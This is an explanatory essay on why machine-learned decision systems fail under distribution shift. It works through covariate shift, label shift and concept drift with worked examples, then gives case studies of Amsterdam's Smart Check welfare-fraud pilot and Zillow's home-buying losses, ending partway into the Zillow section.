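# Why machine-learned office systems fail on unfamiliar cases: distribution shift and professional judgement

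## What a learned system assumes about the cases it will meet

A machine-learned office system is software that does clerical or professional work using patterns learned from past cases instead of written rules. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, property companies to price houses, public agencies to select benefit applications for closer review, and law firms to search and summarise case law. The newest, which run on large language models, take on whole projects. All of them tend to work best when new cases resemble the ones they learned from. Statisticians call any difference between the new cases and the old ones distribution shift. It is a common reason why a system that did well in testing does badly at work.

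Professional work produces unfamiliar cases all the time, such as a loan applicant with an odd employment history, a contract clause that nobody has litigated, or a claimant whose papers are missing for a good reason. Simple formulas often beat experts on repeated decisions, so people are not the better choice by default. But because of how developers build learned systems, a test score is weaker evidence of how a system will handle professional work than it looks.

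### Fitting a system to past cases

Take a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. For each old loan it has a file, X, with what it knew when the customer applied (income, debts, years in the job), and an outcome, Y: repaid or defaulted. A developer picks a family of formulas f with adjustable numbers, and a loss function L, which sets a penalty for each wrong prediction. A training program then adjusts the numbers until the average penalty over the n past loans is about as low as it will go:

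minimise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a methodological commentary for business researchers, describes empirical risk minimisation as the dominant way to train predictive models. This method minimises the average penalty for errors on past cases, and nothing in its formula refers to future ones. A bank, for example, cares about the average penalty on loans it has yet to make, and a low penalty on old loans carries over only if old and new loans come from the same source.

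A flexible enough formula can memorise its training cases and score well on them, yet do badly on new ones. To check for this, developers hold some cases back at random, train the system on the rest and score it on those they held back. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the cases into k parts and repeat the exercise k times, holding back a different part each time. If a system gets 95% of 1,000 held-out cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on further cases of the same kind is about 93.6% to 96.4%.

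The margin applies only to cases "of the same kind". It accounts only for chance variation in which cases were drawn, and it assumes that every case, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). A random split cannot test that assumption, because the held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases and share whatever was peculiar to that year, branch or clientele.

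Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, write that the assumption that new cases will resemble the training data rarely holds in practice, and they measured what happens when it fails. They divided three long-running collections into periods: American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews, and abstracts of scientific papers. They trained models on everything up to a given period and tested them on every period, whereas a standard held-out test would have given only the same-period score. Models with the best same-period scores lost accuracy fastest on later periods, because they relied on fine details that went out of date. Models that used general-purpose pretrained components started with lower scores but declined more slowly. The rates of decline do not transfer to office decisions, which are unlike portraits and product reviews. But an office that picks the system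 with the best held-out score probably faces the same problem, and may be picking the one that will lose accuracy fastest.

### Three ways the cases can change

Write P(X,Y) for the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of a file and its right answer. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The probability that a file and an answer occur together can be written as the probability of the file times the probability of the answer given the file, or as the probability of the answer times the probability of the file given the answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the main kinds of shift by which of these probabilities change and which stay fixed.

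In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose that self-employed people made up 5% of the bank's applicants, and that after it opens an online channel they make up 30%. A self-employed applicant with a given file is exactly as likely to repay as before. There are just more of them. A system that had learned P(Y|X) exactly, for every possible file, would need no repair. Real systems learn it well only where training cases were plentiful, and elsewhere their formulas extrapolate. The standard repair is to weight each old loan by

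w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and train again. If the mix within each group has not changed, a self-employed loan gets a weight of 30/5 = 6 and any other loan 70/95, or about 0.74. The weighted average penalty on old loans then estimates the average penalty on new ones. The price is that a small number of old loans now drives much of the result. For a file of a kind that never occurred in training, the ratio divides by zero and weighting has nothing to work with. Engineers call such a file, or one of a very rare kind, an out-of-distribution input.

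Label shift runs the other way: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. An office that sorts customer letters might find that refund claims, normally 10% of its post, rise to 40% after a faulty delivery, although each refund claim reads much like the old ones. Only the base rate has moved. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out the correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem once the office knows the new frequencies:

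P_new(y|x) ∝ P_old(y|x) × P_new(y) / P_old(y)

If the system gave an ambiguous letter a 30% chance of being a refund claim, the correction multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability to 72%. Without the correction, a system that sorts by the more likely category puts that letter, and every letter like it, in the wrong tray.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). If a legislature lowers the income ceiling for a benefit on 1 January, some files that should have been approved in December should be refused a week later. In credit scoring, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. Some writers use the term only when P(X) stays the same, but the wider sense is more useful for offices, where P(X) seldom does. Reweighting old cases does not help, because their recorded answers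 are now wrong. *Shift Happens* classes this kind of shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between file and answer has changed in an unknown way. If the office knows what changed, as with a published rule, it can at least write the new rule in by hand.

Concept drift can also arise when no rule has changed and people behave as they always did. Let U be a fact that matters but that the file lacks, such as whether the applicant's employer is about to close. Then

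P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) P(u|X), summed over the values u of U

Suppose that, among applicants with identical files, 5% default if their employer is sound and 50% if it is closing. The default rate for that file is 5.9% when 2% of the employers are closing and 9.5% when 10% are. The correct estimate changes, but the file doesn't show why. Most office records are tables that leave out relevant information in this way. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that such changes are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas in image recognition people keep giving the same picture the same label.

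Real changes are hard to sort into these kinds. The kinds usually occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti note, and under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot separate covariate shift from label shift. An office that gets more files with certain features, and has no outcomes for them yet, cannot tell from the files alone whether more people of that type are applying or one outcome has become more common and is producing more such files. Knowing how the cases arise helps. A borrower's circumstances and habits lead to default, so a change in who applies suggests covariate shift. A disease produces symptoms, so an epidemic suggests label shift.

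Lending changes for several reasons at once. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026), which uses 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, lists economic cycles, regulation, demographic change and feedback from the model's own decisions. The feedback arises when, for example, a bank rejects everyone with a low score. The bank never finds out which of them would have repaid, so its next training set no longer contains them.

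### Language models and the cases nobody can count

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The training method is the one described above, where x is the preceding text, y is the token that came next, and the penalty is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on graded attempts at tasks. When someone in an office pastes in a tenancy dispute and asks for advice, the dispute and the question become x.

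A language model's training text includes a large part of the public web and much else, so far fewer requests are wholly unfamiliar to it than to a loan formula with thirty columns. But outsiders cannot tell which requests are unfamiliar. A bank can count the self-employed applicants in its own training files, while an office that buys access to a language model has nothing comparable to count. The office therefore cannot calculate the weights above or be confident that a given failure came from distribution shift.

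*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 a year earlier, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the team had revised its criteria and list of companies. Training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores. If the test questions were in the training data, the test was not truly held out, and a high score partly measures memory. Wan and colleagues also observe that reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and a grader scores them, has shifted attention away from internet text, so a list of websites describes less of the training than it once did.

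Legislators have begun to require disclosure, with modest results so far. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports five summaries found by 12 January 2026, after what it describes as an exhaustive search. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by the same three researchers in March 2026, reports that none came from OpenAI, Google or xAI, while the small teams behind the open models Apertus and SmolLM had produced good ones. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" under twelve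 headings but, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, does not define how much detail that means.

Even full compliance with both laws would tell an office little about how its system was trained. The laws require information such as the sources and types of data. An insurer's claims manager who read such a summary would probably not learn whether the training data included many marine cargo claims, or which answers the graders had rewarded. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues more broadly that the practices, standards and rationales behind the datasets stay hidden.

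### What makes professional judgement open-ended

Copying an invoice total into a ledger involves one relevant fact, one permitted action and one standard of success, all fixed in advance. Open-ended professional judgement is work in which the relevant facts, the options and the standard of success are not all fixed in advance, such as deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exception to the rent rules. Five features of this work cause trouble for learned systems, and most professional jobs have some of them to some degree.

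Decisive facts are often missing from the record. For example, a caseworker may remember that the applicant sounded frightened on the phone, or an auditor may know that the finance director has just resigned. These facts are the U in the formula above. The professional can also look for them with a call or a site visit, while a system that scores a fixed file can use only what the file contains.

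Some labels record an official's judgement, such as whether an application merited investigation, rather than an event, such as a loan default. A system trained on these judgements learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes, and a score of 95% means that it agreed with the officials in 95% of cases. Labels that do record facts may exist only for the cases that someone chose to examine, so nobody knows how many false claims are among the unopened files. This is the problem of selective labels. A held-out test has the same problem, because its cases went through the same selection.

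Professionals sometimes have to judge what the goal should be. For example, a client might ask her lawyer whether she can terminate a supply contract. A good lawyer may work out that the client needs a lower price, and that threatening to terminate would serve her better than terminating. A learned system is trained on a loss function that someone chose beforehand, and nobody can tell from its score on that function that the function was wrong for this client.

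Each kind of exception is rare, but together they are common. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in 1954. A formula predicts, from facts such as age and temperament, that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula's prediction, even though its data include no professors with broken legs, because everyone knows that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out.

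Adding a column for broken legs would not help much, because there would be too few cases to estimate its effect and the next exception would be a different one. A language model can handle a broken leg better than Meehl's formula can, since its training text says a lot about them and it can use a note in the file that mentions one. If nobody wrote the note, it has no advantage. People who are allowed to depart from a formula may also see exceptions where there are none, so the example alone does not show who should decide.

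Rules also change when courts overturn precedents, ministries rewrite guidance or firms alter their appetite for risk. This produces concept drift that starts on a specific date. P(Y|X) can change overnight for thousands of files, while nearly all the training cases are still labelled with the old answers. A professional who reads about the change can apply it the next morning.

### What a few more unusual cases do to accuracy

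Suppose a tool gets 98% of routine cases right and 60% of unusual ones. If u is the share of unusual cases, its overall accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − u) + 0.60 × u = 0.98 − 0.38u

The developer tested it on a mix with 5% unusual cases. The office that buys it has 15%.

| Per 1,000 cases | 5% unusual | 15% unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on routine cases | 19 | 17 |
| Errors on unusual cases | 20 | 60 |
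| All errors | 39 | 77 |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 92.3% |
| Share of errors from unusual cases | 51% | 78% |

Overall accuracy drops by less than four percentage points, which a manager might attribute to early problems with a new tool, but the number of errors nearly doubles. The tool and its accuracy on each type of case are unchanged, so the drop comes from a change in the mix of cases. If the file shows whether a case is unusual, this is the simplest form of covariate shift.

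The test would have given the developer little warning. If 5% of cases are unusual, a trial of 200 includes only about ten of them, and a system that gets 60% of unusual cases right could easily score 40% or 80% on so few. A developer who reported only overall accuracy would not have noticed either result.

Shift explains the rise from 39 errors to 77, but not the tool's 60% accuracy on unusual cases, which was there from the start. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change in the case that a competent professional would handle easily. Whether the tool is brittle therefore depends on how experienced staff perform on the same unusual cases, which the table does not include. If they get 95% right, the tool is brittle, but if they get 62% right, the cases are simply hard.

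### Failures with other causes

A system can fail on a strange-looking case for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. People tend to blame the strangeness of the case, and sometimes they are right.

- Lack of ability. The system does the task badly even on the kind of case that filled its training set. A held-out score for that kind of case, if anyone calculates one, is already low before the system goes into use.
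- Bad labels. The system agrees with the recorded answers, and the recorded answers are wrong. Its test score can be excellent. The fault comes to light when independent experts decide a sample of the cases afresh.
- A wrong objective. The system accurately predicts something other than what the office needs, for instance which claims will be cheap to close when the question was which are valid. More data of the same sort only makes it better at the wrong job.
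- Plain unpredictability. The outcome depends on things that nobody can know at the time of the decision. A freshly trained system and a well-informed professional then do about equally badly.

A faulty data feed can also look like distribution shift. If a software update starts sending ages in months instead of years, P(X) changes in the recorded data although the customers are the same. The solution is to correct the feed.

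Attributing a system's failure to distribution shift requires three findings. The first is that the cases, or their right answers, differ from those in training. The second is that the system does worse on the changed cases than on the old kind. The third, which people most often skip, is that a system with suitable training cases, or a competent professional, would have done better on the changed cases.

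The main case in *Robust Predictive Modeling* is a large American online retailer that wanted to predict, from a new customer's first 30 days, whether that customer would buy again within a year. The retailer built its model in September 2013 and needed a full year of history for each customer, so it could train only on people who had first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it had launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion; no earlier offer had gone beyond 20% off. The training data therefore included no customers who first bought after the promotion began, although the promotion was almost a year old when the company built the model.

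The company then used the model on customers who first bought between October 2013 and February 2014. The commentary reports AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen customer who left above a randomly chosen one who stayed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.686 for a model that combines many decision trees, and from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network.

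Bad labels are an unlikely explanation because repeat purchases are recorded, and the objective did not change. The new customers' data looked clearly different, which suggests covariate shift. There is also evidence of concept drift, because large emailed discounts were associated with customers leaving in the old data but staying in the new data. That evidence comes from comparing how two separately trained models use the same feature, so a change in the mix of customers could explain part of it.

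The decision-tree model was already 0.264 short of a perfect score before the promotion, and 0.314 short after it. Only about a sixth of the final shortfall appeared with the new customers. The rest was there before, and came from the model's lack of ability or the customers' unpredictability. Even that sixth may not mean the model was out of date, because, on the third finding, customers who come for a giveaway may be harder for anyone to predict. Training a model on the new customers and scoring it on others like them would test this. A score clearly above 0.686 would mean the old model was out of date, while a score of about 0.686 would mean that nobody could have predicted the new customers' next purchases from their first 30 days.

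## Welfare applications in Amsterdam: the Smart Check pilot

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a system that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. Few public systems of this kind are as well documented. The city gave journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on those records itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method and results of that analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries the magazine article from the same investigation.

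In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first reading, so that investigators would open fewer files and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the purpose was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to repay the excess. In one document, the city projected that the system would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

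### How the system scored an application

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a case, so that staff can see how much each fact counted. In simplified form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Each x is one of 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. Each f is a curve that the training program fits to past cases, and b is a constant that sets the general level. The first part of the formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

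The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcodes, but this could not guarantee equal treatment. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) explains that a feature that looks harmless can be linked to a sensitive one, and that a model using it may disadvantage the same people.

When Smart Check flagged an application, one enforcement officer checked whether it deserved investigation and another investigated it, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. An officer from the income department then made the decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

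### Learning only from the files that someone opened

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The gap arose because the city had investigators' verdicts only for files that a caseworker had already found suspicious.

This is the problem of selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people apply, caseworkers send 70 files to investigators, and the investigators find errors in 35. If 2% of the 930 unopened files also contain errors, the true error rate is 5.4%. If 10% do, it is 12.8%. The records of the 70 investigations are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only those records cannot tell which rate is correct, however many he holds back for testing.

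Selection also limits what a model can learn from the files it is trained on. If caseworkers open every file with a missing bank statement and hardly any others, nearly all the training cases lack a statement, whether or not the investigation found an error. The model then cannot learn that a missing statement matters, even though that is what made the caseworkers suspicious. The "clean" cases in such a training set are applicants who looked suspicious but turned out to be fine, while most applicants never looked suspicious.

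If officials then use the model to choose the next files, the gap in the records can perpetuate itself. Lighthouse Reports (2024) quotes a Dutch data protection officer as saying "We will find fraud here because we have looked" about the older practice of searching for benefit fraud in poor neighbourhoods.

The label "investigation worthy" was also an opinion about a file, and the city acknowledged that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If the people labelling files habitually misjudged one group, the model could reproduce that error.

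### What a score of 0.56 means when few applications are faulty

Because more than half of Smart Check's training cases had the label "investigation worthy", its scores need the same Bayes correction as the refund letters in the earlier example, this time downwards. The correction is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

live odds = training odds × (odds of the live base rate / odds of the training base rate)

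If the base rate was 50% in training and 7% in live use, the corresponding odds were 1 and 7/93, or about 0.075. The threshold score of 0.56 corresponds to training odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives live odds of 0.096, so an application that just reached the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. For an even chance, the training odds would have to be 93/7, or 13.3, which corresponds to a score of about 0.93.

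This correction lowers b in the scoring formula by 2.59, the natural logarithm of 13.3. Every application's total drops by the same amount, so the applications stay in the same order. The correction can reduce the number of flags, but it cannot make the model better at distinguishing faulty applications from sound ones.

The example is only an illustration, because 7% is the rate at which caseworkers flagged people and not the rate at which applications were faulty. The true rate may be lower, since many of the flagged files turned out to be in order, or higher, since nobody investigated the rest. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote to the city in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The result depends heavily on which rate is right:

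| Live base rate | What a score of 0.56 means | Score needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 7% | 9% | 0.93 |
| 13% | 16% | 0.87 |

At any of these rates, a threshold of 0.56 is far too low for a city that wants most of its investigations to find something. But the calculation also assumes label shift, in which sound applications in live use look like the sound cases in training. That is doubtful because the labels are selective, covering only people whom caseworkers had investigated. If ordinary applicants look less suspicious than those people, they may get lower scores, and the system would then raise fewer false alarms than the table shows.

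### The first test and the bias it revealed

The city tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to judge fairness by the false positive share, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group. It wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. The measure is also practical when labels are selective, because it requires verdicts only on the applications the model flagged.

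The model did badly by this measure. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do before introducing a system, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

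Lighthouse Reports gives detailed figures for the original model. The last two rows of this table follow from the others by arithmetic:

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
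| Worth investigating, as a share of all | 47% | 60% |
| Model was right, as a share of all | 60% | 58% |

Whether the model was fair depends on the measure used. A non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch person in the same position. But among the people flagged, the model was wrong more often about those who were Dutch. Lighthouse Reports notes that such conflicts are unavoidable when the true rate of cases worth investigating differs between groups, so the city had to choose which kind of unfairness it most wanted to avoid.

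The bottom two rows suggest that part of the later trouble came from the model's lack of ability, which greater similarity between old and new cases would not have fixed. About half the cases behind these figures were worth investigating, so they resembled the training set far more than a normal stream of applications. Even on this familiar mix, the model was right only about 60% of the time. For non-Dutch people, it did slightly worse than a rule that flagged everyone, which would have been right in 60% of cases. These figures may understate what the model could do, because a model can put cases in a useful order even when its yes-or-no decisions are poor.

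### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are labelled "investigation worthy". A developer gives each worthy Western case and each unworthy non-Western case a weight of 1.25, and every other case a weight of 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group is worthy, so nationality no longer predicts the label. A model trained on these data is less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality.

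Amsterdam's weights changed in the same directions, but the numbers in this example are invented. Unlike the bank's reweighting, which matched old loans to new customers, Amsterdam's only removed a pattern from the old cases. It did not make the 3,400 suspicious files more like everyday applications.

The repair worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. The city did not try to correct other differences, and some grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the new weights widened that gap. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

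Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. The team, whose internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, was more confident. The Algorithm Register still includes the city's claim that the model could judge better than a member of staff which applications deserved investigation.

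### What happened with live applications

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

The pilot led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Applications flagged by the model were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. A city spokesperson replied that the city's own bias analysis had not covered whether applicants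 had children.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that, in the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may differ because the results were counted differently. Either way, the comparison with caseworkers is weak. Staff reviewed applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It had to compare the model's 2023 results with caseworkers' earlier ones, and a change in the applicants could have helped or hurt the model's performance.

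Lighthouse Reports' account of the number of investigations deserves more weight because Lighthouse published the totals behind its analysis. Those totals also have flaws. When the city reran its work, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test cases, and its results for the reweighted model did not exactly match its earlier bias report.

### Why the results changed

Lighthouse Reports calls the deterioration difficult to attribute, but the increase in flags is easier to explain. Wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, and a threshold chosen for a training set with many faulty files would produce that result. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold.

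The pilot also offers a rough check on the Bayes calculation. If the original model had kept the error rates in the table above, and only 7% of applications had been worth investigating, about one flag in ten would have been right. The pilot's success rate was much higher. It stayed close to that of the caseworkers, who on Bodaar's figures found something in somewhat under half of their investigations. The comparison is loose, because the pilot used the reweighted model and "worth investigating" is not quite the same as "wrongdoing found". Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that ordinary applicants got lower scores than the cleared suspects in the training data, and that label shift was therefore only part of what had changed.

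The base-rate gap does not explain why the bias reversed. In the data behind the table, 53% of Dutch people and 40% of non-Dutch people were innocent, meaning there was nothing to investigate. Because a smaller share of non-Dutch people were innocent, a model that wrongly flags the same share of each whole group must flag innocent non-Dutch people about 1.3 times as often as innocent Dutch people. If the city balanced its model this way on such a mix and then used it where about 93% of both groups were innocent, it would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. The pilot instead showed a bias against Dutch nationals.

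Some other change in the applications may be responsible. The pilot came more than a year after the last test applications, and the people who applied, or the meaning of certain features in their files, may have changed by then. The city returned only totals for groups such as men, women and people under 30. These totals can show that the error rates changed, but not whether applicants' assets or address histories also changed.

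Chance could account for some of the reversal. Suppose the model flagged 160 of 1,600 applications, half of them wrongly, and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean that about 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval would run from women being about 20% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 90% more likely. The pilot would have needed roughly 380 wrong flags, almost a quarter of all applications, to distinguish a 22% gap clearly from chance. Lighthouse Reports describes the difference between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, so chance is a less convincing explanation for it.

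The people who decided which flags were wrong may also have changed their standards. In the earlier test, they knew that their reviews would not affect the applicant. In the pilot, their decision could lead to a summons or a delayed payment, so an investigator might reasonably demand stronger grounds before calling a file suspicious. Because the labels are so subjective, this change would alter the measured errors through concept drift in the recorded answers, even if the applications and the model's scores stayed the same.

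The pilot's bias against Dutch nationals and women matched the bias the city had found in its caseworkers' selections, which fits this explanation. If investigators in real cases clear Dutch people and women more readily than others, both groups will seem to be wrongly flagged more often, whether caseworkers or the model selected them. The city could have tested this conjecture by giving the same files to several investigators, without the model's score or the applicant's nationality, and comparing their verdicts.

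Finally, the reweighting may have overcorrected. Its weights offset a link between nationality and the label in past investigations, and part of that link may have come from how caseworkers chose files. If the link was weaker among ordinary applicants, a correction of the same size would push the model too far the other way. The good result on the 2021–22 applications counts against this, but those applications were no longer a fresh test because the city had adjusted the model in response to its results on them. Overcorrection would also do little to explain the result for women, because the weights concerned nationality. Scoring the pilot's applications with the original model as well would help test this explanation. If that model was also biased against Dutch nationals, the reweighting was not the cause.

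There is good evidence that distribution shift caused the excess of flags, but only weak evidence that it reversed the bias. The training cases differed from live applications, and a threshold suited to live applications would have produced fewer flags. But nobody has shown that the applicants changed in a way that would reverse the bias, and the caseworkers, the obvious professional comparison, had a similar bias.

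### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a trial in which the algorithm had shown "enormous bias". The council agreed in April 2024, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, though Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

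Opponents saw the result as confirming an objection they had made before the pilot began. The Participation Council had called for the project to end in March 2022, on the grounds that it affected applicants' fundamental rights and was disproportionate to the small amount of fraud. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm would always risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the algorithm was useful enough to justify that risk. Neither argument depends on why the bias reversed. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the city might have done better to spend the money on staff who could talk to people in person.

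Members of the team saw less reason to give up. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. That request makes sense if small numbers were part of the problem, but a longer pilot would have exposed more applicants to a system that might be treating them unfairly. The city government had written in a letter that October that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

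When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to selecting applications themselves, although the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this, too, was a choice in favour of a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

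## House offers at Zillow and loan decisions at Upstart: models in a moving market

The people applying for welfare in Amsterdam may or may not have changed between the city's tests and its pilot. House prices and credit risk certainly change, often within months, and a company that buys houses or approves loans can lose money when its model adjusts too slowly. Zillow, an American property website, lost several hundred million dollars in 2021 on houses it had bought for more than their resale value. Upstart, an American company whose models assess loan applications, had nearly the opposite problem in 2025, when its models became stricter in response to economic signals that soon faded.

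### How Zillow Offers was meant to make money

Zillow started buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. Owners who wanted a quick sale could ask for an offer, and if they accepted, Zillow bought the house, renovated it and resold it. The trade calls such companies iBuyers, short for instant buyers. In outline, an offer has to satisfy

offer ≤ forecast resale price − renovation − holding and selling costs

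Forecasting the resale price is the hard part, because the sale takes place months later. On its earnings call of 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) said the business depended on accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. The company had used historical data and simulations to test whether it could make them. It had also promised investors that its average profit or loss per home would stay within 200 basis points, or 2% of the sale price. On a $400,000 house, close to Zillow's average at the end of 2021, that allows a profit or loss of up to $8,000.

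Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, said the aim had been to act as a "market maker", a dealer who earns a small margin on each of many trades without betting on price movements. But a dealer who holds each house for months is still exposed to price changes, and a target of 2% left little room for them.

### The forecasts of 2021

Zillow missed its target in both directions. It made 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021, and for the fourth quarter it expected to lose 5% to 7%. On a $400,000 house, that is a profit of about $23,000 in the second quarter and an expected loss of $20,000 to $28,000 in the fourth.

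Management told analysts on the call that house prices had at first risen faster than its forecasting process could follow. After a good first quarter, it decided to buy houses more quickly. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more for houses than it now expected to sell them for.

This was concept drift, because the same house now sold for a different price than the earlier pattern implied. A delay in following the market could explain both errors, since a forecast that lags is too low while growth speeds up and too high once growth slows. Some delay was unavoidable, because Zillow learned whether an offer had been right only when it resold the house. Sales of other houses gave earlier but only indirect evidence.

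In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It paused purchases in October and reportedly hoped to sell about 7,000 houses (Inman, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

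The same announcement included a write-down of about $304 million. To calculate it, Zillow compared what it had spent on its houses with what it expected to get for them after selling costs, and recorded the shortfall as a loss. Zillow had roughly 10,000 homes in stock, so the write-down came to about $30,000 a home. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had contracted to buy but did not yet own. Zillow could not cancel those contracts by closing the service. Judging by its later sales and stock figures, it took on about 8,000 more houses after the third quarter ended.

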